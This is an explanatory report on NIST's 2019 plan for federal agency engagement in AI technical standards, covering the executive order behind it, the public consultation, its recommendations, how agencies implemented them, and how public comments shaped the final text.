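# NIST's 2019 Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Technical Standards

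## What was NIST asked to write, and how did it write it?

In August 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a plan for how federal agencies should take part in writing technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump had required it six months earlier in a wider order on keeping the United States ahead in AI. NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019) advises agencies on which standards projects deserve their time, how deeply to get involved, and what research the government should support. It does not set any AI standards itself. NIST took AI to mean software or hardware that can learn to solve complex problems, make predictions, or carry out tasks that call for human-like perception, planning or communication. Its examples included facial recognition and game-playing software.

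NIST is the US national measurement institute and part of the Department of Commerce. It does not regulate, so it cannot order a company to follow a standard, but it can develop ways of measuring a technology that are good enough for others to adopt. In 1992 NIST started the Text Retrieval Conference, which gives researchers shared data for comparing search methods, and more than 250 groups have since taken part. NIST staff also devised test methods for emergency response robots. By 2019 a committee of ASTM International, a private standards body, was turning those methods into standards, and buyers were using the test results to choose between robots.

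### What a standard is and who writes it

NIST took its definition of a standard from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The guide defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use, to achieve "the optimum degree of order in a given context". A standard may define a term, specify the steps of a test, or set the format in which two systems exchange data. The plan also covers "related tools", such as data sets, benchmarks and testbeds, which developers need to apply a standard or check a system against it.

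Horizontal standards apply across many industries. SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, has worked on horizontal AI standards since October 2017, with projects on terminology, bias and risk management. Vertical standards apply to one sector. In 2019 the Consumer Technology Association, a US trade body, was drafting one on the trustworthiness of AI in health care. NIST saw a use for horizontal standards in wide deployment and for vertical ones where a sector carries particular risks. It noted that developers of horizontal standards often set up formal liaisons with sector groups to keep the two sets of standards compatible.

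In the United States, private organisations do most of this work. Federal agencies send experts to the committees and tell them what the government needs. The agencies may then cite the finished standard in a regulation or a purchase contract. This makes a voluntary standard compulsory for companies that the regulation covers or that want the contract, which gives the government a good deal of leverage over standards it did not write.

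### Circular A-119

The rules for federal involvement are in Circular A-119, a policy from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. Congress wrote the policy's main principles into law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. The revised circular (OMB, 2016) gives agencies two duties.

The first is to use voluntary consensus standards instead of "government-unique" ones, which the government develops for its own use. An agency may make an exception where using a voluntary standard would conflict with the law or be impractical. OMB defines "impractical" broadly, so an agency can decline a standard that would not serve its needs, or that would be more burdensome or less useful than another. If it uses a government-unique standard instead, it must report its reasons to OMB through NIST.

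The second duty, to take part in writing standards, is weaker because it applies only where participation serves the public interest and fits the agency's mission, priorities and budget. Agency staff join committees on an equal basis with other members and may vote or serve as chair, but OMB says their participation does not commit the agency to the committee's decisions.

OMB defines a voluntary consensus standards body by its procedures. It looks for openness to interested parties, a balance in which no single interest dominates, due process, a way to make procedural appeals, and consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. If a standard includes patented technology, the body also needs a clear policy on disclosure and licensing that accounts for the interests of both the patent holders and the companies that will implement the standard.

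The provisions of Circular A-119 most relevant to AI concern timing. If a private body is likely to finish a suitable standard soon enough, an agency should join or at least follow that effort rather than write a competing standard. If no suitable standard exists, the agency may use one from outside the consensus system or develop its own. In 2019 large areas of AI had no finished standard, so the circular allowed agencies some room to act alone. Its default was still for agencies to work through private standards committees, and NIST kept to that default throughout the plan.

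### What the president ordered

Trump signed *Executive Order 13859* on February 11, 2019. It launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy covering research funding, data, training, regulation and standards. The standards objective, in Section 2(d), is for agencies to ensure that technical standards minimise vulnerability to malicious attack and reflect federal priorities for "innovation, public trust, and public confidence". Agencies are also to develop international standards that promote and protect those priorities.

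This objective is in some tension with Circular A-119. An agency that joins a committee as one member among many can argue for federal priorities, but it cannot ensure that the finished standard reflects them. Trump left this tension unresolved in the order. He told NIST to keep the plan consistent with the circular, which kept the private sector leading standards work.

The instruction to NIST is in section 6(d). The Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, had 180 days to issue a plan for federal engagement in developing standards and tools for "reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems that use AI technologies". The deadline fell on August 10. Trump required the plan to include:

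- the federal government's priority needs for standardisation in the development and deployment of AI systems;
- the standards bodies in which agencies should seek membership, with a view to US technical leadership;
- the opportunities for US leadership in AI standardisation, and the challenges to it.

NIST also had to consult companies, universities and non-governmental organisations and, as needed, the Select Committee on AI, the interagency group that coordinated the initiative. In a fact sheet that HSToday reprinted, the White House described the job more grandly, saying NIST was to "lead the development of appropriate technical and safety standards for AI systems". The order put NIST in charge of a plan and left the standards to the bodies that already wrote them.

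NIST answered the second required item more loosely than the order's wording called for. An appendix to the plan lists standards bodies with AI projects under way, including ISO, IEC, the engineering association IEEE, ASTM and the telecommunications arm of the International Telecommunication Union. NIST deliberately did not prioritize any of them, reasoning that federal policy leaves each agency to choose according to its own needs and that new standards initiatives keep appearing in such a fast-moving field. Both reasons are fair, but the president had asked for something closer to a shortlist, and an agency official could not learn from the plan which committee to join first.

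### Why NIST thought the government should act

One of NIST's two main arguments for paying closer attention to standards concerned other countries. NIST wrote that some governments, which it did not name, manage standards work centrally and use it to support their own industries, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace". The worry is that a standard can favour one technology over another, or act as a trade barrier without any tariff. NIST warned that if Americans were missing from the committees, the resulting standards could shut out US companies and agencies or put them at a disadvantage.

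The other argument is about timing. A committee that writes a standard too early may not yet understand the technology well enough, and can lock in an approach that turns out to be poor. If it writes one too late, companies have already built their systems around existing products, the dominant suppliers have market power, and the standard may never catch on. NIST held that both mistakes hinder innovation, and it recommended regularly reviewing and updating standards so that they keep up with the technology.

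Fear of foreign industrial policy was a reason to join the committees early, but setting standards too soon was also risky, so NIST separated topics by how ready they were for standardisation. It judged terminology, data, metrics and performance testing to be readier than safety, risk management or explainability, where it wanted more research first. This division is sensible, but NIST gave no example of a technology that an early or late standard had damaged, and the case rests on general reasoning about markets.

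### How NIST consulted

NIST opened its public consultation on May 1, 2019, with 79 of the 180 days already gone. It announced a request for information that day, covering three areas: the state of existing AI standards and tools, what US leadership in standards would require, and where the federal government should focus its effort. One of the 18 topics was whether the government's existing approach, which emphasized private leadership, was adequate. NIST said it would post all relevant comments received by the deadline, without redaction.

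The original deadline for comments was May 31, but NIST (2019) moved it to June 10 after several interested parties asked for more time. It received 97 comments. The commenters listed in NIST's *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and NVIDIA, as well as standards bodies such as ASTM and the American National Standards Institute. Groups representing hospitals and doctors, a bank, a mortgage lenders' association and a handful of private individuals also commented. Critics of the industry commented too, including the privacy group EPIC and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

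On May 30, before most of those comments had arrived, NIST held a one-day workshop at its campus in Gaithersburg, Maryland. About 215 people attended and another 210 or so watched the webcast, so the plan gives a total of more than 400. In its announcement, *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards Workshop* (2019), NIST said it expected the workshop to produce an annotated outline of the plan. NIST's *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019), dated May 24, gave participants a starting point. It had headings for engagement criteria, the characteristics of trustworthy AI and recommendations, with nothing written under them.

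The speakers on the morning panel came from Microsoft, Nvidia, the White House science office and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The afternoon panel had two IBM representatives and officials from the transport and health departments. No university researcher sat on either panel. NISO's *Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019), an account by a participant from the National Information Standards Organization, records that all the opening speakers wanted a balance between standards and innovation. The writer connected this with a political climate of "low-to-no regulation". The small-group sessions were livelier, and participants there agreed most that agencies should develop ethical standards tied to technical ones. This was awkward for NIST, because OMB excludes institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard.

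The timetable after the workshop was tight. In his slides *NIST AI Activities*, Chuck Romine, the director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, counted 67 days to the plan's deadline and at least 34 responses as of June 4 (Romine, 2019). Roughly 40 more responses are dated June 10, the last day for comments. Romine's schedule had a draft going to federal agencies nine days later, on June 19. The late submissions included those from OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and NIST's staff can hardly have weighed every one at length in that time.

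NIST released the public draft on July 2, a day behind Romine's schedule, and accepted comments until July 19. The draft already had the four groups of recommendations and the four levels of agency involvement that appear in the final plan, so the main structure was in place before anyone outside government had seen a full text. More than 40 organisations responded. Romine had planned to send the final version for clearance on July 30, which left 11 days after comments closed to consider them. NIST submitted the plan on August 9, one day early.

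The consultation was quick and drew many participants. Outsiders had their best chance to shape the plan's overall design in May and early June. Those who waited for the draft commented when NIST had only a few weeks left to change it.

### How NIST and the White House presented the plan

NIST announced the plan to the press on August 12, although a later NIST web page, *Plan for Federal AI Standards Engagement*, gives the release date as August 9. In the announcement, *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*, NIST director Walter Copan stressed cooperation with industry and universities and called for AI standards that are "flexible and inclusive". NIST also highlighted its request that the government "commit to deeper, consistent, long-term engagement" in standards work.

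Michael Kratsios, the chief technology officer of the United States, made a larger claim on behalf of the White House, saying that federal guidance on standards would "ensure AI is created and applied for the benefit of the American people". Advice to agencies about voluntary standards cannot ensure that, and Copan's more modest description is closer to what NIST had written. The wording of Kratsios's statement varied slightly between outlets. An extra phrase about supporting "reliable, robust and trustworthy systems" appears in Wright (2019), *White House Issues Plan for Federal Engagement in AI Technical Standards*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, which represents computing researchers. Wright's post credited the plan to the White House, acting "through" NIST.

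The White House continued to count the plan among its achievements. In February 2020, its science office called the plan the "first-ever strategy for engagement in AI technical standards" in a statement that appears in the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House Releases American AI Initiative* (2020). According to NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, Trump's second administration cited the plan as part of the president's record in a fact sheet accompanying a new executive order on AI in January 2025.

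## What does the plan tell federal agencies to do, and did they do it?

### Nine areas of standards

NIST sorted AI standards into nine areas and marked the status of each as of August 2019. It marked an area "available" if a standards body had approved at least some standards in it, and "being developed" if committees were still writing standards or someone still needed to start. NIST marked all nine areas "being developed". It also marked every area "available" except trustworthiness, its collective name for qualities such as accuracy and security.

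| Area | What it covers, or an example | Approved standards in 2019 | NIST's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terminology | Shared definitions of AI terms | Some | Readier |
| Data and knowledge | Data quality, exchange and privacy; languages for representing knowledge | Some | Readier (data) |
| Human interaction | Usability and accessibility | Some | Readier |
| Metrics | Ways to quantify how a system behaves | Some | Readier |
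| Networking | Wireless links for vehicles | Some | Readier |
| Performance testing and reporting | Tests of a technology, a prototype or a working system | Some | Readier |
| Safety | Related ISO work on machinery | Some | Formative |
| Risk management | Information security risk | Some | Formative |
| Trustworthiness | Accuracy, explainability, security and similar qualities | None | Partly formative |

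The "available" marks make the field look more advanced than it was, because NIST counted standards that committees had written for other technologies. Its example for risk management was ISO/IEC 27005, which deals with information security. This probably explains why the table shows approved standards for safety and risk management, even though NIST wrote that both were "in their formative stages" and needed more research. NIST called the table a snapshot and expected that committees would have to revise and expand most of the standards it counted.

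NIST listed governance, privacy, and societal and ethical considerations separately, as non-technical standards that could inform policy. In 2019, governance and privacy had some approved standards, but societal and ethical considerations had none.

### Tools to go with the standards

NIST also described the tools that standards would need, because a standard for measuring accuracy is of little use to a developer who has no data to measure it on. It wanted data sets to come with a description of who may use them, whether they contain personal information and what access costs, so that researchers could judge a data set before spending time requesting it. It also wanted written use cases that explain how using a system affects people in practice.

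Other tools are for testing. Benchmarks and metrics let developers compare systems, and testbeds let researchers run experiments on realistic systems with operational data. Auditing tools record events so an examiner can compare a system's actual results with what its developers predicted.

NIST's main example was its own Text Retrieval Conference, which supplied shared test data and helped establish measures for the wider AI field. These measures include precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that a system retrieves. By 2019 NIST had extended the evaluations to question answering, news summarisation and video. It admitted that each of its existing evaluations served a particular domain, and it wanted benchmarks for many more domains.

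### How an agency decides where to engage

NIST gave agencies five criteria for judging a standards effort. The group running it should decide by consensus, work openly under clear rules, and include ethicists, economists and lawyers as well as engineers. Its standards should be relevant worldwide, without locking in one product or creating a trade barrier. NIST also favoured a "multi-path" approach, in which agencies consider newer kinds of standards group, such as industry consortia and open-source projects, alongside the traditional bodies.

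Most of this repeats the procedural tests in Circular A-119, which established bodies such as ISO and IEEE would presumably pass. NIST added eleven desirable characteristics for the standards themselves, but these are not very selective either. For example, it gave priority both to standards that apply across sectors and to standards for particular sectors. An official comparing two drafts would find some of the other characteristics more useful, such as NIST's preference for standards that set a level of performance but leave the method open, state their scope clearly, and cover a system throughout its life.

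An agency that has found a suitable effort must then choose how deeply to get involved. NIST described four levels:

- **Monitoring:** staff follow a particular standard or a body's wider programme.
- **Participating:** they comment on drafts and contribute to them, perhaps as observers on the committee.
- **Influencing:** they build relationships with the main companies and foreign participants, and offer expertise both formally and informally.
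- **Leading:** they convene the group, edit the standard, act as liaison between committees, or serve on the standards body's board.

NIST gave agencies little guidance on when each level of involvement is appropriate. It advised them to get involved early, when a committee is settling its scope and choosing its leaders, but it did not relate the level to an agency's budget or to the harm a poor standard could do.

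The plan also tells agencies to take five practical steps: work out what they want AI for, learn the existing rules on standards, survey the available standards and tools, use those that fit, and help write any that are missing.

### A hypothetical case

Suppose that in late 2019 a federal agency that runs hospitals wants to buy software that reads chest X-rays. The standards projects in this hypothetical example come from the plan's appendix.

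The agency first defines its purpose, which is to buy software that flags urgent scans for a radiologist, not to regulate AI. Its staff then read Circular A-119 and contact the Interagency Committee on Standards Policy, which advises agencies on how to apply the circular.

The survey of existing standards found several relevant efforts, none of them finished. IEEE has projects on the quality of data sets for medical AI and on terminology for evaluating AI medical devices. The Consumer Technology Association is drafting standards on definitions and trustworthiness in health care, and the International Telecommunication Union has a focus group on AI for health. Judging by their titles and scopes, none would give the agency a way to check whether the software is as accurate on the agency's patients as on the developer's.

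In the fourth step, the agency uses existing standards. NIST pointed out that standards for data formats, cybersecurity and privacy can apply to AI even though they were written for other technologies. The agency can put those standards in the purchase contract.

Only the missing accuracy test is left for the fifth step. The agency looks for partners with a similar need, such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The agency might monitor SC 42's general work on bias and take a leading part in one medical project. For that project, it has to find a suitable expert and give them time to attend. The plan is not much help in choosing the project, because two of the bodies have relevant health projects under way and NIST's criteria don't clearly favour either.

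### The missing shortlist

NIST declined to rank the standards bodies mainly because federal policy leaves the choice to each agency. But it could have suggested committees and still left the choice to the agencies, just as it suggested which agencies should lead on its recommendations without ordering them to do anything.

NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 1, 2022, nonetheless says that the plan "addresses" which bodies agencies should join. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, took the same view in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which rated the requirement "implemented" and found that the plan covered each element the president had asked for. That rating is generous, because GAO treated a list of bodies working on AI as advice on which ones to join.

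### Coordination and staff

NIST ended the plan with four recommendations and suggested lead agencies for many of the actions under them. The plan set no deadlines and provided no funding. NIST's 2022 report to Congress is the main record of what followed.

The plan's first recommendation was that agencies learn more about AI standards and coordinate their work. NIST suggested that OMB reinforce federal policies on matters such as data quality, and that the Commerce Department and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, build up a trained staff.

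The plan's clearest result was the appointment of a Standards Coordinator. NIST had asked an interagency AI subcommittee to designate one, and the subcommittee chose Elham Tabassi, chief of staff of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the contact for the 2019 request for information. The role almost certainly came from the plan, since NIST described it to Congress in almost the same words. According to its web page on the plan, NIST also created a post for an associate director for IT standardisation to help run its AI standards work.

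An interagency working group followed in April 2021, 20 months after the plan. Its members share government positions on draft standards and encourage other agencies to take part. They must meet at least three times a year, but they work by consensus and can only make recommendations. The group still exists under a new name. Its NIST charter, updated in November 2026, is now titled *ICSP Coordination Working Group for Super Intelligence (SI) Standards (CWGSIS) Charter*. The charter does not define "super intelligence", and the duties it lists are ordinary liaison and information-sharing.

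Tabassi also drew up a questionnaire on agencies' needs and current involvement, and the 2022 report includes the answers. Nearly all the agencies considered AI relevant to their work, but their direct participation in AI standards activities was "minimal". Some saw value in doing more but lacked the resources. Agencies consistently said that serious involvement depends on senior leadership. Several also expected their own operational needs to drive their standards work, which makes coordination harder.

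This was a poor result, given NIST's 2019 call for deeper engagement. Participation may have risen from an even lower level, but nobody can tell, because NIST published no count of agency staff on AI committees in 2019 and did not report in 2022 how many agencies had answered the questionnaire.

Agencies also made slow progress on staffing. NIST had recommended a clear career and promotion path for people who work on AI standards. In March 2022 agencies were still reviewing their options, and NIST was working with OPM on an AI occupational series, a formal category of federal job. GAO found that OPM had listed the relevant skills in July 2023 but had not created the series by September. OPM officials told GAO that a single series did not suit agencies' needs because AI work spans many occupations, and that competing legislative priorities had caused delay.

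Congress had separately required the series in the AI in Government Act of 2020, so OPM was neglecting a legal requirement as well as NIST's advice. Even a finished series would have covered AI jobs in general, and would not by itself have rewarded an engineer for years of work on an ISO committee. NIST reported no action on the data policies it had wanted OMB to reinforce.

### Research on trustworthiness

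NIST next recommended research into how standards could address trustworthiness, and suggested that the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and other research funders lead it. NIST did much of this work itself. It started research on explainability, bias, security, user trust and evaluation, and prepared reports that included a method for evaluating users' trust in AI and a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems.

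This research fits the plan closely, since NIST had named explainability and security as subjects on which committees needed a stronger technical basis. NIST presented the research to Congress as a response to the plan, but also said it had chosen the topics based on its legal mandates and the needs of industry, other agencies and researchers, so the plan was probably one of several influences.

NIST also counted NSF's National AI Research Institutes, which bring universities, companies and agencies together on research themes. NSF launched that programme in October 2019, two months after the plan, so the plan probably did not prompt it. The plan may have had more influence on NSF's 2021 call for proposals, which provided for NIST to be involved in an institute on trustworthy AI.

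### Partnerships with companies and researchers

The plan also called for more public-private partnerships. NIST suggested that the Commerce Department lead work on benchmarking, and that the department and NSF lead research on how ethical considerations relate to standards.

Between August 2020 and June 2021, NIST ran, sponsored or co-hosted six workshops on trustworthiness, bias, explainability, data sharing and measurement. For explainability, it released a draft paper proposing four principles, invited public comments, and used a January 2021 workshop to discuss the issues commenters raised. It was also working with companies at its cybersecurity centre to agree on common terms for adversarial machine learning that future standards could use. These activities match the plan well, although NIST would probably have done some of them anyway as part of its ordinary research.

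The other items under this heading are more varied and, though useful, have little connection with technical standards. They include fairness research that NSF funded jointly with Amazon, and efforts by the National Institutes of Health to make biomedical data more usable for AI. NIST also listed a planning tool from the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing and property agency, that helps organisations develop an AI investment strategy.

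NIST had less to report on standards committees. The first action under this recommendation was for agencies to participate more in "targeted venues", especially while new standards were at an early stage. In the 2022 report, NIST did not name any AI standards committee that an agency had joined or led since the plan came out.

### Work with other countries

The last recommendation was that agencies promote US priorities abroad, exchange information with "like-minded countries" and track foreign governments' standards strategies. NIST suggested that the Departments of Commerce, State and Justice lead the information exchange and the tracking.

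In March 2021 NIST helped the State Department prepare a report for Congress on working with allies to create AI standards. The US and British governments had signed a declaration on AI research in September 2020 and then opened a dialogue to carry it out. The United States also became a founding member of the Global Partnership on AI, which brings governments and experts together on practical projects. These steps are consistent with the recommendation, but an appropriations act required the State Department's report, and NIST did not show that the plan had led to the work with Britain or to US membership in the partnership.

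In the 2022 report, NIST included US work on the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies. That work cannot have followed from the plan, because the OECD's members had already adopted the principles when NIST finished the plan, which refers to them. Congress was responsible for some other items in the report, including a national advisory committee on AI, which it created in a defence authorisation act.

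NIST recommended tracking foreign strategies in 2019. Two and a half years later, in March 2022, it was about to begin a year-long study of China's role in international standards bodies over the previous decade. The study would cover AI and other technologies, and would look at committee leadership, the quality of China's participation and possible US responses.

### What outside reviewers checked

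Two outside reviews covered the executive order, and both counted NIST's plan as a requirement met. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023), in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, searched public records in late 2022 for evidence on 45 requirements in two executive orders and the AI in Government Act. They could verify fewer than 40 per cent as implemented. In their detailed count, they verified 11 and could not confirm another 26 either way. A year later, GAO's audit confirmed that NIST had issued the plan and consulted outsiders as the president required.

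Neither review checked whether agencies had followed the plan's recommendations. The best evidence is still NIST's own questionnaire. It is hardly independent, but NIST had no obvious reason to understate what agencies were doing.

Lawrence and colleagues found that agencies were more likely to meet the executive orders' requirements when these set a deadline and called for a specific product. This may help explain the record, since the plan was a single document due in 180 days, while its recommendations were open-ended advice to many agencies, with suggested leads who had no duty to accept the role.

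Compliance was poor even with binding parts of the same executive order. The researchers found that only five of the 41 agencies they thought the order probably covered had posted a required plan on regulating AI. This may overstate the failure, because they had to estimate which agencies the requirement applied to. GAO later found that the White House science office had designated 14 of the 23 civilian agencies GAO audited to carry out the order but had not properly informed them, and some did not know they had been designated.

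*Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), an earlier Stanford HAI white paper by the same three researchers, attributed the low rate of implementation to a "leadership vacuum and capacity gap". The agencies that answered Tabassi's questionnaire had described much the same problem. A shortlist of standards bodies could have helped them decide where to send their few experts, though it would not have given them more staff or more committed leaders.

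## What does the plan mean by trustworthy AI, and how did outside comments change it?

Trustworthiness was the only one of NIST's nine areas with no approved standards in 2019. NIST argued for working on it mainly on economic grounds, saying that people would adopt AI systems sooner if they trusted them, and that wider adoption would bring growth and further innovation. But developers had only a limited ability to analyse how an AI system reaches its decisions or to measure how trustworthy it is. NIST thought that standards, tools and strategies for managing risk could help. It wanted developers to consider the qualities that make a system trustworthy early in the design, and to test for them during development and use.

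This argument conflates trust, which is people's attitude towards a system, with trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves it. A company can increase trust through good marketing without improving its product. Measurement could connect the two, because reliable test results give buyers a reason to trust the better system, but only for qualities that can be measured. Microsoft (2019) commented on the draft that metrics could capture only some attributes of AI systems. It asked NIST to aim for metrics of "specific and quantifiable" attributes, but NIST left that qualifier out.

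Others doubted that the market would reward trustworthiness. CSET (2019), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warned that pressure to release products quickly could lead companies to neglect safety standards. It noted that early private efforts such as MLPerf, a benchmarking project, had focused on things like training performance. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton (2019) thought companies had little incentive to make their models easy to audit. It wanted NIST to work with industry to find out whether trustworthy AI pays, since companies would pursue it on their own if it did.

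### Which qualities count

The plan explains trustworthiness by listing characteristics, without defining the term. Its appendix of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "AI system". The draft and the final plan each contain two such lists, and all four are different.

| Characteristic | Draft: text box | Draft: note to the table of standards | Final: text box | Final: executive summary |
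|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, explainability, reliability, safety, security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes | No | No | No |
| Privacy | Yes | No | No | No |
| Resiliency | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Objectivity | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | No | No | Yes | No |

NIST probably changed "robustness" to "resiliency" to make the wording consistent, since the draft already used both words. In many places it also replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable, robust, and trustworthy", the phrase in Trump's order. That phrase treats robustness as separate from trustworthiness rather than part of it. By the same reasoning, NIST should also have removed reliability from its list of what makes AI trustworthy, but it kept it.

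Objectivity is harder to explain, because the plan's main text doesn't indicate what NIST meant by it. NIST may have included it in response to several requests for fairness. MITRE (2019), a non-profit that does research for the government, argued that people must perceive AI as fair and unbiased. IBM (2019) put fairness first among the foundations of trustworthy AI. Ryan Day of the General Services Administration (GSA) found the word "fairness" only once in the draft and suggested that fairness might deserve separate treatment.

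NIST did not add fairness to any of the lists, though it did want standards to identify and minimise bias. Objectivity is a poor substitute for fairness. A hiring system can apply the same rule to every applicant and still reject far more people from one group, and whether that is acceptable is a question about fairness.

In the draft's text box, NIST also admitted that there was "still much discussion" about which characteristics determine trustworthiness. NIST deleted that statement from the final version, even though it had just changed its own list of characteristics.

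### Privacy, governance and ethics

NIST dropped privacy from the characteristics of trustworthy AI but kept it in the plan's second table, alongside governance and ethics. The draft had called these "additional" standards, which NIST changed to "non-technical" standards. Its examples were an IEEE draft on handling ethical concerns during system design and two ISO/IEC standards, one on how organisations govern information technology and one that gives a framework for privacy architecture.

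Privacy does not fit the new non-technical label well. Privacy architecture is a fairly technical subject, and a note to the plan's first table lists data privacy as a topic of data standards, so NIST treated privacy as technical in one table and non-technical in the other.

The explanation beside the second table came from the U.S. Chamber Technology Engagement Center (2019), part of the US Chamber of Commerce. It had asked NIST to distinguish technical standards from non-technical ones, because technical standards cannot address every ethical issue. NIST used both points almost word for word. The Chamber also wanted research funders, especially NSF, to encourage non-technical standards, and NIST then added its recommendation that NSF help lead research on ethics and standards. The consulting firm Accenture had also requested a role for NSF, so the recommendation may not be due to the Chamber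 alone.

NIST was cautious about ethics in both versions of the plan. It reported broad agreement that AI standards must take account of ethics, but it doubted that anyone yet knew how to do this or had enough science to support it. In a joint comment, three research and advocacy groups concerned with the risks of technology asked NIST to add that work on ethical standards was already under way (Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, 2019). They were concerned that readers might otherwise conclude that nobody was dealing with the problem. Microsoft argued that engineers on standards committees would struggle with legal and ethical questions, which should go to specialists. NIST added Microsoft's sentence but not the one the three groups requested.

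Microsoft had a fair point about engineers' training, but that is a reason to add people with other training to the committees, not evidence that ethical provisions are premature. Elsewhere in the plan, NIST asked for committees that include ethicists and lawyers.

Another passage on ethics came from Accenture, which had called ethics "a mostly qualitative science" and advised organisations to decide which values their products should reflect. NIST printed this nearly verbatim as a note without crediting Accenture, though it had credited IEEE and the Center for Data Innovation for longer extracts from their comments in the first round. Accenture's advice falls short of a shared standard because it lets each organisation choose its own values.

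Commenters also disagreed about tying ethics to risk. In the draft, NIST had reported some consensus that how a standard treats ethics should depend on the degree of risk to humans. SIIA (2019), a software industry association, agreed. The three groups wanted NIST to delete the sentence because it implied that some systems need little or no ethical consideration. NIST kept it and added the type, likelihood and consequences of the risk. It also wrote that the level of risk would help decide which AI standards were needed.

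### How much the comments changed

NIST's *Public Comments* (2019) lists 43 submissions on the draft, 28 of them dated July 19, the final day. At least seven came from federal agencies or their staff. OpenAI, Google, Amazon and EPIC had all commented in the first round, but none is listed under its own name as commenting on the draft.

NIST published the draft and the comments, so readers can compare them with the final text. A match is strong evidence that a comment influenced the plan only where the wording is identical or nearly so. Where the plan only moves in the direction a commenter wanted, someone else may have asked for the same change, or NIST's staff may have thought of it themselves.

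The table compares selected requests with the final text. Two of the commenters listed are trade groups. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) represented the views of more than 65 member technology companies in its *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019). BSA (2019) represents software companies, including Microsoft and IBM.

| Commenter | Request | Outcome | Final wording or position |
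|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Recognise that existing standards can apply to AI | Accepted, nearly verbatim | Some were "originally developed for other technologies" |
| Three groups | Call for standards that support safety throughout a system's life | Accepted verbatim | "function in a robust, secure and safe way throughout their life cycles" |
| Three groups | Add fairness and accountability to the text box | Half accepted | Accountability only |
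| Three groups | Delete the sentence leaving risk decisions to system owners | Sentence kept but qualified | Owners "and users" decide, "within existing regulations and policies" |
| Three groups | Take a "principled, but flexible" approach to standards in regulation and procurement | Rejected | "Be flexible in selecting AI standards" |
| ITI | Create a federal coordination board | Rejected | A single Standards Coordinator |
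| BSA | Create a formal channel for industry | Rejected | A "feedback loop" with standards bodies |
| BSA | Publish a roadmap for work with ISO, IEEE and others | Rejected | No standards body singled out |

Besides following Microsoft on the first row, NIST adopted Microsoft's description of the many types of organisation that write standards, and its argument that existing governance standards apply to AI as much as to other technologies. Microsoft had asked NIST to mark governance as "available" because of those older standards, and the final table does so.

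The three groups made ten requests. In support of the one about life cycles, they noted that it matched the OECD's AI principles, which the US government had already endorsed, so NIST could accept it with little political risk. NIST also added "security" to its list of uses for AI testing, exactly where the groups had suggested. The evidence that comments changed the plan is weaker for accountability, because IBM had asked NIST to convene work on a whole accountability framework and NIST did not do so.

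They objected to the sentence about system owners, arguing that an AI system's risks also fall on people who do not own it. Their example was makers of autonomous vehicles, who already have to work within regulations and standards. The qualification NIST added addresses the regulations, but it does less to address the risk to a pedestrian, who neither owns nor uses the car. By contrast, Gwynne Kostin, a GSA employee, called the original passage an important caveat in GSA's comments, because officials who want to be safe tend to default to the strictest approach.

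Federal staff had some of the clearest effects on the text. NIST adopted a phrase about uniform "vocabulary and nomenclature" from another GSA employee, Jasmeen Bowmaster. Ponikvar (2019), at the Department of Homeland Security, noticed that the practical steps for agencies did not include choosing a level of engagement, and NIST added the missing step in Ponikvar's wording. NIST took the recommendation for a career path in AI standards almost word for word from Bright (2019), an FDA employee. It dated this comment July 22, three days after the deadline.

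### Requests for firmer commitments

NIST was much less willing to add new institutions or obligations. The board ITI proposed would have brought together all the relevant agencies to agree on their requirements and share their few experts. The interagency working group that followed in 2021 had a similar purpose. NIST did make a smaller change for ITI, advising agencies to engage when a standard falls short of their needs as well as when none exists.

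ITI also warned that requiring a single standard in a regulation or purchase contract could stop an agency from choosing a better fit, shut out suppliers that support a different standard, and raise costs. ITI thought procurement officers often cited standards they did not properly understand, and recommended referring to a range of standards, preferably international ones where appropriate. NIST did not add this advice, though it kept the draft's general recommendation to be flexible.

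Allowing a broad range of standards involves a trade-off, because suppliers could choose the easiest one to meet. The word "principled" might have helped prevent this, since flexibility alone gives an agency no reason to reject a weak standard.

ITI disagreed with the plan more fundamentally. It wrote that nobody should treat standardisation as a way to gain national advantage, and that leadership means building consensus, ensuring quality and getting people to use the resulting standards. It considered the number of participants or positions held a poor measure of leadership. NIST still kept its definition of "leading", which relies heavily on such positions, and its advice to champion US priorities abroad.

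BSA proposed a framework for managing AI risk, and it was also concerned that companies would not know what federal representatives were doing on international committees. It suggested a working group or advisory committee where officials would report on their activity and hear from industry and researchers. NIST instead told the Standards Coordinator to ensure a feedback loop with standards bodies. Kostin had wanted such a loop to also include the public.

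CSET supported BSA's request for a roadmap and asked NIST to name priority standards bodies, or at least set out a process for choosing them. The draft had not addressed priorities among these bodies. In the final plan, NIST added that it was deliberately not singling any out, so the comments may have led it to defend the omission.

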